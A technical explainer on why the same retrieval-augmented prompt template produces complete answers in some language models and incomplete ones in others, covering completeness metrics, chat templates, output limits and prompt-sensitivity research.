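# Prompt sensitivity across language models: why one retrieval-augmented prompt template gives complete answers in one model and incomplete answers in another

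## What a retrieval-augmented prompt contains and when an answer is incomplete

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. A search step first picks passages from a collection of documents, and the model then receives those passages along with the question. Organisations use RAG when the answer is in material the model was not trained on, such as internal manuals or recent court decisions. The developer normally writes the instructions once, in a prompt template, which is a fixed text with slots for the passages and the question. Software fills the slots for each new question.

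A filled-in template is ordinary text, so a developer can send the same one to any language model, but the answers often differ in how complete they are. One model may report every fact the question calls for, while another, given the same passages, stops after two facts or replies that it cannot find the answer.

### From question to answer

In an invented example, a customer asks the help page of an online computer shop, "How do I return a faulty laptop?" A complete answer contains six facts: the customer must report the fault within 30 days, quote the order number, erase personal data, pack the charger, and use the prepaid label, and the refund arrives within ten working days.

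Before any customer writes in, the shop's software cuts its documents into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, and the retriever picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical pipeline and notes that some systems then rerank or compress the passages. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) includes a "consolidator", a step that reduces the passages to fit the model's input limit.

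The software inserts the remaining passages and the question into the template, then wraps the result in the model's own markup (its chat template). The model generates its answer piece by piece, based on the prompt and what it has already written. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches the developer's cap on output length. If the shop is testing the system, a human or a second language model checks the answer against the list of six facts.

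*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) represents the generation step as y = G(x, Z, I), where the model G produces the answer y from the question x, the retrieved context Z and the instructions I. Comparing two models on one template means changing G while keeping x, Z and I the same.

Giving every model the same retrieved passages takes some care. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models up to 100 passages per question. When the passages exceeded a model's input limit, they dropped the lowest-ranked ones until the rest fit. This rule is sensible, but a model with a small limit can then receive fewer facts than another model from what looks like the same prompt.

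### The parts of the prompt

The shop's template might look like this, from top to bottom:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Answer the customer's question using only the documents below. |
| Fallback instruction | If the documents do not contain the answer, reply "I could not find this." |
| Delimiter | `=====` |
| Passages | `Document 1: {passage 1}` … `Document 5: {passage 5}` |
| Delimiter | `=====` |
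| Question | `Question: {question}` |
| Output format | Reply in plain sentences, without headings. |

The delimiters separate document text from the developer's instructions. The fallback instruction applies when the search has failed. Any part of the template can also act as a cue, a signal about how to answer, even if the developer did not intend it. For example, a developer may ask for plain sentences only to control the layout, but the model may then write less than it would in a bulleted list.

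The fallback instruction in this template doesn't specify whether the documents "contain the answer" when they contain only part of it. If the five passages contain five of the six facts, one model could reasonably report those five and another reply that it found nothing.

Published templates differ widely in how much they request. Cao and colleagues tell the model to answer concisely, to write "Answer:" and to "only include the answer words or phrases". They then list numbered documents, which they describe as possibly useful, and end with the question. They don't say what to do if the documents lack the answer. This wording suits datasets of short factual questions, where their scoring first checks whether the output contains the reference answer as a string.

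An older template has nearly the opposite emphasis. Yang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Inference with Reference*, needed realistic RAG answers to test a method of speeding up text generation. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, seven guidelines, one of which invites extra detail "to respond thoroughly and comprehensively to cover multiple aspects in depth". Their fallback rule also covers a case that the shop's template does not. If the documents cannot answer the query completely, the model should use the facts they contain and add none of its own. Even with this encouragement, the answers in their test set averaged only 122 tokens (word fragments), about a paragraph.

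When the laptop question is put into both templates, the reply "Use the prepaid label" arguably follows the terse template's instructions but fails the thorough template's. A tester who uses the terse template and then grades against all six facts is partly measuring how far each model disregards the instruction to be brief.

### Completeness and evidence use

To measure what an answer lacks, an evaluator needs a list of the facts it should contain. Evaluators call each atomic fact on the list a nugget. The idea predates modern language models. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and to the "pyramid method" for grading summaries, which gives a fact more weight the more human summarisers include it. Questions that call for long answers can have many nuggets. Those in the TREC 2024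 RAG collection have between 6 and 20, with an average of 13.9.

Completeness is the share of required nuggets that the answer states. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) calculates it both for vital nuggets alone and for all nuggets. Graders label each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is welcome but not required, and then mark whether the answer supports it fully, partially or not at all. Under strict scoring, only full support counts. For example, the paper prints five nuggets, among others, for a question about African rulers and the Atlantic slave trade. Of the four vital ones, the answer fully supported two, partially supported one and did not support the other. It partially supported the single "okay" nugget. Strict completeness for these five is therefore 2/4 = 0.50 for vital nuggets and 2/5 = 0.40 for all of them. Counting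 partial support would raise the second figure to 4/5 = 0.80, so a completeness score is hard to interpret without its counting rule.

The evidence use rate is the share of required nuggets present in the passages that also appear in the answer. It helps show where the fault lies, which completeness alone does not. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the same ratio as "context utilization", and *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) calls it the "transfer rate".

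In the invented laptop case, the retriever finds five of the six nuggets but misses the passage about the refund. Model A replies that the customer should report the fault within 30 days and use the prepaid label. Model B states all five retrieved facts.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Required nuggets | 6 | 6 |
| Required nuggets in the passages | 5 | 5 |
| Required nuggets in the answer | 2 | 5 |
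| Completeness | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Evidence use rate | 2/5 = 0.40 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

Model B's answer is incomplete, but rewording the instructions would not help because the model already used every nugget it received. Model A left out three nuggets that were in its passages. When every stated nugget comes from the passages, completeness equals the share of nuggets retrieved multiplied by the evidence use rate. For model A, that is 5/6 × 2/5 = 2/6.

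A model can also supply a missing nugget from what it learned in training, which makes the answer more complete without changing the evidence use rate. Ru and colleagues count such facts separately, as "self-knowledge". Samuel and colleagues' statement that the generator has no opportunity to include a nugget that the search missed is true for the shop's private refund policy, but too strong for facts that a model may already know.

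Evidence use rates can be low in practice. Tu and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ten documents for each of 54 TREC questions. When they chose the documents with their own selection method, the documents covered 80% of the nuggets. The model included 33% of those in its answers, which contained 27% of the full list. When they chose documents with the help of the answer key, coverage rose to 89%, but completeness fell slightly, to 25%. That fall is within the noise, but the experiment shows that retrieval can clearly improve without making answers more complete.

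Three other properties of an answer are easy to confuse with completeness.

Ru and colleagues measure correctness as precision, the share of an answer's claims that agree with the reference answer. Model A made two claims, both true, so its precision is 1.00, but its completeness is 0.33. A scorer who checks only for mistakes will pass this incomplete answer.

Ru and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, and model A again scores 1.00. Some software defines it more loosely, as the absence of contradiction between the answer and the passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, under this looser definition, answers written with no passages at all scored 0.978, above the 0.893 to 0.902 of the real RAG systems, because there was nothing for them to contradict. The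 same answers would score zero under the stricter definition. Omitting information does not lower the score under either definition.

Length is an easy proxy for completeness to measure, but a longer answer may just use more words to state the same facts. Too little space can still make an answer incomplete, as when a tight output cap cuts it off mid-list. When Tu and colleagues asked their model for about eighteen sentences instead of twelve, the evidence use rate did not change and completeness dropped by 0.003. They tested only one small model, so a stronger one might use the extra space better.

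### Where a system loses facts

Barnett and colleagues listed seven failure points after building three RAG systems: one for reviewing research papers, one for tutoring students and one for answering biomedical questions. The table below groups the seven by where the fact went missing.

| Failure point | What happens | Did the fact reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The documents do not contain the answer | No |
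| Missed the top-ranked documents | The passage exists but ranks too low for the system to return it | No |
| Not in context | The system retrieves the passage, then drops it before filling the template | No |
| Not extracted | The model fails to find the answer among noisy or conflicting passages | Yes |
| Wrong format | The model ignores an instruction to give, say, a table or a list | Usually |
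| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed for the user's need | Usually |
| Incomplete | The answer is right as far as it goes but omits available information | Yes |

The missing refund date in the laptop case counts as "missed the top-ranked documents", and model A's three omissions count as "incomplete". Only "not extracted" and "incomplete" directly lower the evidence use rate. Incorrect specificity can also lower it, depending on the grader. For example, an answer that advises the customer to report the fault "soon" only partially supports the 30-day nugget, so it gets no credit for that nugget under strict scoring.

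In the case described by the "not in context" row, the passage would appear in a log of the search results but not in the final prompt. Any comparison of models therefore has to base the evidence use rate on the passages in the final prompt.

It is seldom possible to tell from the answer alone which failure occurred. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, extend the list to sixteen error types and give examples. In one, a user asks what sentences two defendants received, and the system gives only one of them, four years. The retrieved passages did not include the other sentence, although the answer looks as if the model stopped early. In another, the system retrieved the missing information, but the reranker placed it below the cutoff, so the model correctly replied that the context did not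 mention it. In a third, the user asks how a dividend reflected a company's strong results, and the model repeats the results but leaves out what the dividend demonstrated. Leung and colleagues class this one as a true incomplete answer.

The share of errors that each stage causes depends on the system. Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier on 832 wrong answers from their pipeline. It traced about two thirds to the steps before generation and labelled only 17 as incomplete answers. They then passed more passages to the model and improved how they split documents. The number of wrong answers fell to 534, and the share that the classifier assigned to generation rose from 33% to 54%.

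These counts are rough because the classifier's choice of responsible stage matched the human annotators' in only 58% of cases. The classifier also received only answers that a language model had already marked as incorrect, so the counts may leave out true but partial answers like model A's.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports that expert graders found medical RAG systems frequently failed to retrieve necessary information, and that the models left relevant passages uncited. Answers were less complete where required evidence was missing or uncited. However, a model can use a passage without citing it, so citations are an imperfect sign of use.

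### Prompt sensitivity and model-prompt interaction

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes minor changes to a template. One of its measures is output consistency, which is the share of test items on which a model gives identical predictions under different templates. This works for short answers, but for long answers the change in completeness is more useful. Two paragraphs about returning a laptop will almost never match word for word, though both may contain the same five nuggets and so be equally complete.

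This definition depends on the task staying the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires prompt variants to share the task or grading rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. Rephrasing "Answer the customer's question" meets that standard, but replacing the terse template with the thorough one doesn't, because it changes what counts as a good answer. Many studies also count format changes as prompt variants, which makes their figures hard to compare with Messing's.

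Sensitivity describes one model at a time. A comparison of models raises a further possibility, that the wording which helps one model hurts another. Suppose that the shop writes a second template with the same content, but moves the task instruction from the top to the end. These completeness scores are again invented:

| Completeness | Template 1 | Template 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
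| Model A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Template's average | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two templates have the same average score across the two models, but switching from template 1 to template 2 raises model A's score by 0.33 and lowers model B's by 0.33. A developer who tested only template 1 would choose model B, and one who tested only template 2 would choose model A.

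The model-prompt interaction is the part of a score that depends on the pairing. In simplified form, a score is the sum of four terms:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

Model B averages 0.08 above the overall figure of 0.58, and template 1 has an effect of zero, so the overall figure, model effect and template effect together predict 0.67 for model B with template 1. The observed score is 0.83, and the difference of 0.17 (calculated from unrounded values) is the interaction. For model A with template 1, the interaction is −0.17. If the second template had lowered both models' scores by 0.20, both models would be sensitive to the prompt, but the interaction would be zero and model B would score higher than model A under either template.

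Messing estimates these terms from real scores, along with terms for test items and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. On a safety benchmark where three language models judged other models' answers, the average effect of wording was negligible, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4% of the variance. So an interaction can be sizeable even when the prompt's average effect is close to zero, as in the invented table. Neither test involved retrieved passages or completeness, so the percentages should not be applied to RAG.

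Averages can also hide sensitivity within a single model. If a model is tested on two questions and answers the first correctly only under template 1 and the second only under template 2, both templates score 50%. The model looks stable, although every answer depended on the wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the spread on each question as well as between template averages. It also sets aside questions that the model fails under every template, because consistent failure would otherwise look like robustness.

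The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so chance adds to the apparent effect of a prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts due to the test item, the change of prompt and the run, and treats the prompt share it reports as an upper bound. If model A's answer contains two nuggets under one template and four under another, and the shop has run each template only once, the difference could be due to chance.

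## Explanations from software and theory: why models respond differently to the same text

Two models given the same prompt template seldom receive the same input, because each model's software adds its own markup to the developer's text, splits the result into tokens differently, and may delete some of it. Printing the exact input to each model is therefore a good first step in finding out why one omits facts.

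### The chat template

Developers train chat models on conversations that a chat template has converted into one long string. The template uses special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for the purpose, to mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Each model family has its own template.

Suppose the computer shop sends its two instructions as a system message (the slot for a developer's standing instructions) and its passages and question as a user message. Two widely used open models would treat them as follows:

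| Part of the shop's prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma 2 2B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Very start | No extra token | A token for the beginning of the text |
| Instructions, as a system message | A block labelled "system" | An error, because the template has no system role |
| Passages and question, as a user message | A block labelled "user" | A block labelled "user", with different markers |
| Signal to begin the answer | The opening of a block labelled "assistant" | The opening of a block labelled "model" |

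To use Gemma 2, the shop has to move its instructions into the user message, next to the customer's question. Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system message if the shop sends none. This message names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant, and Gemma 2 would not receive it.

Such differences also occur in published comparisons. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an earlier method that skips or repeats some of a model's layers (the successive steps that process each token). The earlier method's original evaluation code used a chat template with a system message for two models, one without a system message for a third, and no chat template for a fourth.

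Models can also split the same words into different tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* mentions that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B has a single token for it. The same passages can therefore use more tokens in one model than in another. If the input limit is 8,192 tokens, a prompt that comes to 8,000 tokens in one model fits, but the same prompt might come to 8,800 in another and exceed the limit by 608. Some software then returns an error, and some truncates the text without warning. Truncation would delete the shop's instructions if it cuts from the start, or the customer's question if it cuts from the end.

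### A test in which the chat template lowered accuracy

Westerhoff and colleagues tested six models on 200 maths questions each, with and without the model's own chat template. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. It asked for only the final answer, in a box, and contained one worked example ("What is 1+1?"). Each model could write at most 50 tokens.

| Model | Correct answers out of 200, without chat template | Correct answers out of 200, with chat template | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
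|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 2 | −39.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41 | 5 | −18.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 45 | 14 | −15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 73 | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44 | 40 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 67 | −0.5 |

Accuracy fell in every model, although the half-point fall in Qwen3-8B amounts to a single question. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore left the chat template out of their main experiments. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their other results show why developers should not omit the template as a general rule.

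The largest fall, in Qwen3-32B, depended on how the prompt fitted the chat template. In the 200-question test, the worked example and the real question were in the same user message. In a larger test of 10,000 questions, the researchers also tried presenting the example as an earlier question and reply, as chat templates normally do. Qwen3-32B then scored 51.4% with its chat template, the best of its six prompts, compared with 34.8% for the prompt without the template. The wording and grading software also differed, so the arrangement may not explain the whole gain.

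The chat template's effect also depended on whether the prompt included a worked example. On the easiest level of a set of competition problems, the template cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 39.7% to 9.9% without an example. With one, accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.6%, and at the next two levels it rose slightly.

The output limit also affects scores, and it can change whether a chat template helps. With a limit of 50 tokens, a chat template raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 0.4% to 40.1%. With a limit of 512 tokens, the template lowered the score from 89.8% to 83.3%.

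A RAG answer also has to stop in the right place. Chat models learn to produce an end marker after a reply inside their own template. Without the template, a model may keep writing after its answer, for example by inventing another question. Westerhoff and colleagues cut each answer after the first complete box before grading, so extra text did not affect their grading, but the shop's customers would see it.

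### Output limits and hidden reasoning

An answer that hits the output cap can look as if the model chose to leave things out.

Qwen3-32B often started to reason in prose, although the prompt asked for the boxed answer only, and ran out of space before writing the box. Westerhoff and colleagues raised the limit to see how much this mattered. The table gives accuracy, with the share of answers that had no box in brackets:

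| Output limit | Easiest questions | Second-hardest level | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 63.2% (8.0%) | 16.6% (58.6%) | 5.6% (75.2%) |
| 512 tokens | 71.4% (0.4%) | 57.6% (16.0%) | 15.4% (61.6%) |
| 1,024 tokens | 71.6% (0.0%) | 70.6% (2.6%) | 37.0% (34.6%) |

The smaller Qwen3-8B put its answer in a box straight away on every question. With a 50-token limit, it scored 28.2% on the second-hardest level, compared with 16.6% for the larger related model. A tester who saw only those two figures would pick the wrong model for any use that allows longer answers.

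A prompt can also fail differently in different models under the same token limit. The original prompt had no worked example and showed the required format with the placeholder word "ANSWER" in the box. Qwen2.5-3B ran out of tokens before writing a box in 99.5% of cases, and Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 43.8%. Adding a worked example nearly eliminated both failures and raised accuracy by 22.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.6 points for Qwen3-8B. LLaMA-3.2-3B had few such failures with the original prompt, and its accuracy barely changed (19.4% before, 19.2% after).

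Many newer models write out their reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Some providers count this reasoning towards the output limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and each of the six facts about returning a laptop takes 40. A model that answers directly needs 240 tokens and finishes easily. A model that first uses 880 tokens for reasoning has 120 left, enough for three facts, so its completeness is 0.50. If the reasoning uses all 1,000, the customer gets an empty reply.

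Turning the reasoning off saves space but can make answers worse, and how much worse can depend on the prompt. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that label online comments. When gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, was forced to answer directly, its F1 score (a measure that penalises both missing and wrong labels) fell from 0.629 to 0.495 with a basic instruction, but only from 0.755 to 0.723 with an instruction improved by automatic search.

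### Learned length and the meaning of "concise"

Many incomplete answers end well short of any limit because the model produced the end marker. A model learns when to produce this marker mainly in post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, which makes the end marker more likely at points similar to where those answers stop. Most developers then train it further on ratings of its own answers. If the raters tend to favour thorough answers, the model's answers grow longer.

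The examples and ratings also determine how strongly a cue such as "be concise" shortens the answer. The phrase might mostly come before one-sentence answers in one company's training data and before short paragraphs in another's. The first company's model would then answer the shop's template with one fact and the second company's with four, although both had followed the instruction as they had learned it. Companies rarely publish this data, so outsiders can seldom confirm this explanation for a particular pair of models.

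Aleksandrov and colleagues showed on a small scale how training examples shape the form of an answer. They left the weights of gpt-oss-20b unchanged and trained only extra vectors that accompany the input. When the training examples contained only final labels, the model stopped reasoning and answered directly. When the examples also included the model's earlier reasoning, it continued to reason, even though the training did not reward it for reproducing that text.

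A simple calculation shows how much a small difference in the tendency to stop can matter. Suppose that a model ends its answer with probability p after each sentence. The chance that the answer reaches sentence n is the chance of not stopping n − 1 times in a row:

P(at least n sentences) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The expected length is 1/p sentences. For two invented models whose answers give one of the six laptop facts per sentence:

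| | Model C, p = 0.10 | Model D, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length | 10 sentences | 4 sentences |
| Chance of reaching a sixth sentence | 0.90⁵ = 0.59 | 0.75⁵ = 0.24 |
| Expected completeness | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Model C writes ten sentences on average, yet 41% of its answers do not reach the sixth fact. A model can therefore give many incomplete answers even when its average answer seems long enough.

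In real models, the probability of stopping varies with the text already written. If an answer opens with "Follow these six steps", the model is unlikely to end it after the third. A cue that leads to such an opening can make an answer more complete without mentioning completeness, which is one reason format changes can matter.

Developers describe these differences in their prompting guides. In its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), OpenAI says the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred more of the user's intent. Its GPT-5 guide, from the same year, describes a "verbosity" setting that controls the length of the final answer but not the amount of reasoning. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* (2025) describes Gemini 3 as less wordy by default and tells developers to ask explicitly if they want a chattier style.

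The guides also differ on where instructions should go. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI advises developers to put instructions both before and after long reference material, or only before it if the instructions appear once. For Gemini 3, Google recommends putting instructions or questions after the material. Anthropic's *Long context prompting tips* suggest placing long documents near the top and the question at the end. The shop's template puts its instructions at the top, which matches OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 more closely than Google's for Gemini 3.

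These guides are useful evidence of what developers believe about their models, but they give few details of the tests behind the advice. All three companies have released newer models since 2025, so the specifics may have changed.

### A bound on the change in the next token

The explanations so far concern particular cues and limits. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) treats the model as a mathematical function to address the more general question of why rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can affect the output at all.

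After each layer, the model represents the prompt so far as a list of D numbers, called a hidden state. Let h₀ be the hidden state for one wording and h₁ the hidden state for another, at the same layer. Let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to a particular next token y when the hidden state is h. The quantity of interest is how much the logarithm of this probability changes:

Δ log π = log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)

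A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its slope there. To first order,

log π(y | h₁) = log π(y | h₀) + g · Δh + R

Here Δh = h₁ − h₀ is the difference between the two hidden states. The gradient g is a list of D slopes, which give the rate at which log π(y | h) changes at h₀ as each of the D numbers increases. The dot in g · Δh means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. R is the remainder, the error of the straight-line approximation, which becomes negligible when the hidden states are very close together. Dropping it leaves

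Δ log π ≈ g · Δh

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the product g · Δh can never exceed the length of g times the length of Δh, where the length ‖·‖ of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine lies between −1 and 1. Therefore, as long as the approximation holds,

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

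For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with g = (0.3, −0.4) and Δh = (1, 2). The approximate change is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the new wording multiplies the token's probability by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. The bound is 0.5 × 2.24 = 1.12, more than twice the size of that change.

The token y can be any token, including the end marker. Model C's stopping probability is 0.10 and model D's is 0.25, a difference of log(0.25/0.10) = 0.92 in log probability. A reworded prompt could produce a change of this size by moving the hidden state a long way, or by moving it slightly if the end marker's probability is very sensitive to small movements.

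Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven small models with at most four billion parameters each. They used twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, as well as a set of open-ended instructions. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ between two wordings grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the two still rose. In contrast, an image classifier they examined moved pictures of the same class closer together for much of its depth. Liu and Chu conclude that language models fail to group prompts with the same meaning, which allows the outputs to differ.

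A high upper bound allows a large change but does not cause one. At a distance of 70, it is also doubtful that the remainder is small enough to ignore. If it is not, the formula is not a strict bound on the true change. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. They also report that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound showed greater sensitivity in their answers. However, no family had more than three models, and the Llama family had only two, so a straight line would fit its results whatever they were.

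Their intervention better shows that differences between hidden states carry much of the prompt's effect. They ran a model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from another wording, and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer letter was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of 12. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The greater effect of later replacements is less surprising, since they left fewer layers in which the original wording could still have an influence.

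When Liu and Chu replaced one word of the template with a synonym, the two smallest Qwen1.5 models reacted more if the word was in the second half of the template, while the 4B model reacted more if it was in the first half. Typing errors generally changed the hidden state more than paraphrases did, probably because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens.

They also found that the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did, except in two of the GPT-2 models. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because some templates ended with "Answer:" or included a request for a single letter, while others stopped after the last option. A model could sensibly begin a full sentence after one template and give a letter after another.

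### Word combinations inside 50 models

Hidden states are hard to interpret, so the *Interactions* paper breaks a model's score into contributions from combinations of words. These combinations are unrelated to the model-prompt interaction, despite the shared name. The paper's example is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, whose sense comes from neither word alone. To measure its contribution, the researchers hide the words in turn and record the score v, the log odds that the model gives to the correct next token:

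I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(only green) − v(only hand) + v(neither)

With invented scores of 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the contribution is 1.2. Contributions for larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting, and all the contributions add up exactly to the model's score.

The researchers then changed minor details of the template, such as capital letters and separators, and checked whether the contributions stayed the same. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

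The paper's sensitivity score divides the change in each strong contribution by its average size under the two templates, then averages the results. It runs from 0 (no change) to 2 (for example, when every contribution reverses sign). Among 50 open models, it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model was far from stable on this measure. In the cases the paper examines closely, 60% to 80% of the strong contributions changed substantially even when the final answer did not.

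Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity: instruction fine-tuning, larger model size, at least one worked example in the prompt, and a dense design, in which every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the researchers suggest that changing the template can send the same words through different ones. All four factors mainly stabilized the contributions of small groups of words and had little effect on those of large groups, which were the least stable.

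However, the evidence on model size is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found a slightly larger spread of scores across prompts in the 70B Llama-2 chat model (0.156) than in the 7B model (0.133). The 2024 study measured performance, not internal contributions, so both findings can be true.

The exact match between contributions and score also does not prove that the model computes its answer from these combinations, because the match follows from the formula and would hold for any function. The paper adds evidence that about 3% to 5% of the contributions are enough to reproduce the score closely. The method also requires a lot of computation, since ten words have 1,024 possible combinations and twenty have over a million. The researchers reduced the computation by merging words or treating some as fixed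 background, but a RAG prompt with thousands of words is much larger than anything they analysed.

### How a better prompt changes an answer

Aleksandrov and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when a prompt improves its score. They compared GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions in ordinary language, with two methods that train vectors instead of rewriting text. In one main experiment, Gemma 2 2B-IT assigned labels to comments and had to list them in a prescribed order.

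Most of GEPA's gain disappeared when the researchers ignored the order of the labels, so the rewritten instruction had mainly changed how the model presented its answer. The information was already in the model under the original instruction, where a simple classifier reading the hidden states could identify most of the correct labels by the middle layers.

Something similar could happen in RAG. A model may have identified every required fact in the passages, and a change in the prompt's wording may affect only how many of them it includes in its answer. The labelling result makes this plausible but does not establish it, since five fixed labels are much easier to represent than facts scattered over several documents.

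The result also varied by model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, GEPA raised the F1 score from 0.466 to 0.728 even with label order ignored, so better formatting cannot account for that gain. The optimized input was also about 2,000 tokens longer.

Large changes in a model's hidden states were a poor sign of a useful prompt. Meaningless padding of the same length as the optimized prompt also moved Gemma's hidden states considerably, but its performance fell. Applying the average shift caused by GEPA to every example worked no better than applying a random shift of equal size.

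Copying the shift for each individual comment did work. Averaged over both directions, doing so at a late layer closed 92% of the gap in next-token probabilities between GEPA and one vector method, and 83% of the gap between GEPA and the other. The effect of a prompt therefore depended heavily on the particular input. For the shop, wording that helps with questions about laptop returns may do little for questions about warranties, even in the same model.

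### Training models to ignore wording

If sensitivity comes partly from training, different training might remove it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, tests this in two Llama and two Qwen models.

The thesis first compares the gap between the best and worst template over a whole dataset with the gap on each question. On average, a fixed ranking of the templates left 54% of the variation on individual questions unexplained. The unexplained share was above 70% for some datasets but only 15% for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Choosing the best template overall would therefore leave much of the sensitivity.

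The usual remedy is to train on several phrasings of each task, but Sadrieh found that the phrasings partly work against each other. In Llama3.2-1B, for 57% of the weights, at least one phrasing would raise the weight while another would lower it. Averaging the changes across phrasings cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. The conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the text's exact wording.

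To deal with this, Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES discards the smallest adjustments to each weight, finds the direction that prevails among the rest, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random instead. In the two smallest models, these methods roughly halved the variation between phrasings on individual questions. Accuracy fell somewhat in Llama3.2-1B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

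The advantage disappeared in the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of LoRA. The larger models varied less between phrasings whichever method he used. Ordinary training on shuffled phrasings mostly gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

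Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the conventionally trained Llama3.2-1B was most erratic. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. A RAG model trained this way could likewise omit the same fact under every wording.

### From one token to a complete answer

Most of the internal measurements concern a single next token, whereas a complete answer may run to hundreds. The probability of a whole answer a₁, a₂, …, a_T is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

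log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log π(a_t | prompt, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

Liu and Chu's bound applies to one term of this sum. One could add up the bounds for every token, but each is loose, and the total would be looser. The sum also describes only one exact sequence of words. A nugget such as "report the fault within 30 days" can appear in many sequences, and the probability that the answer includes it is the combined probability of all of them. None of these studies estimates that probability.

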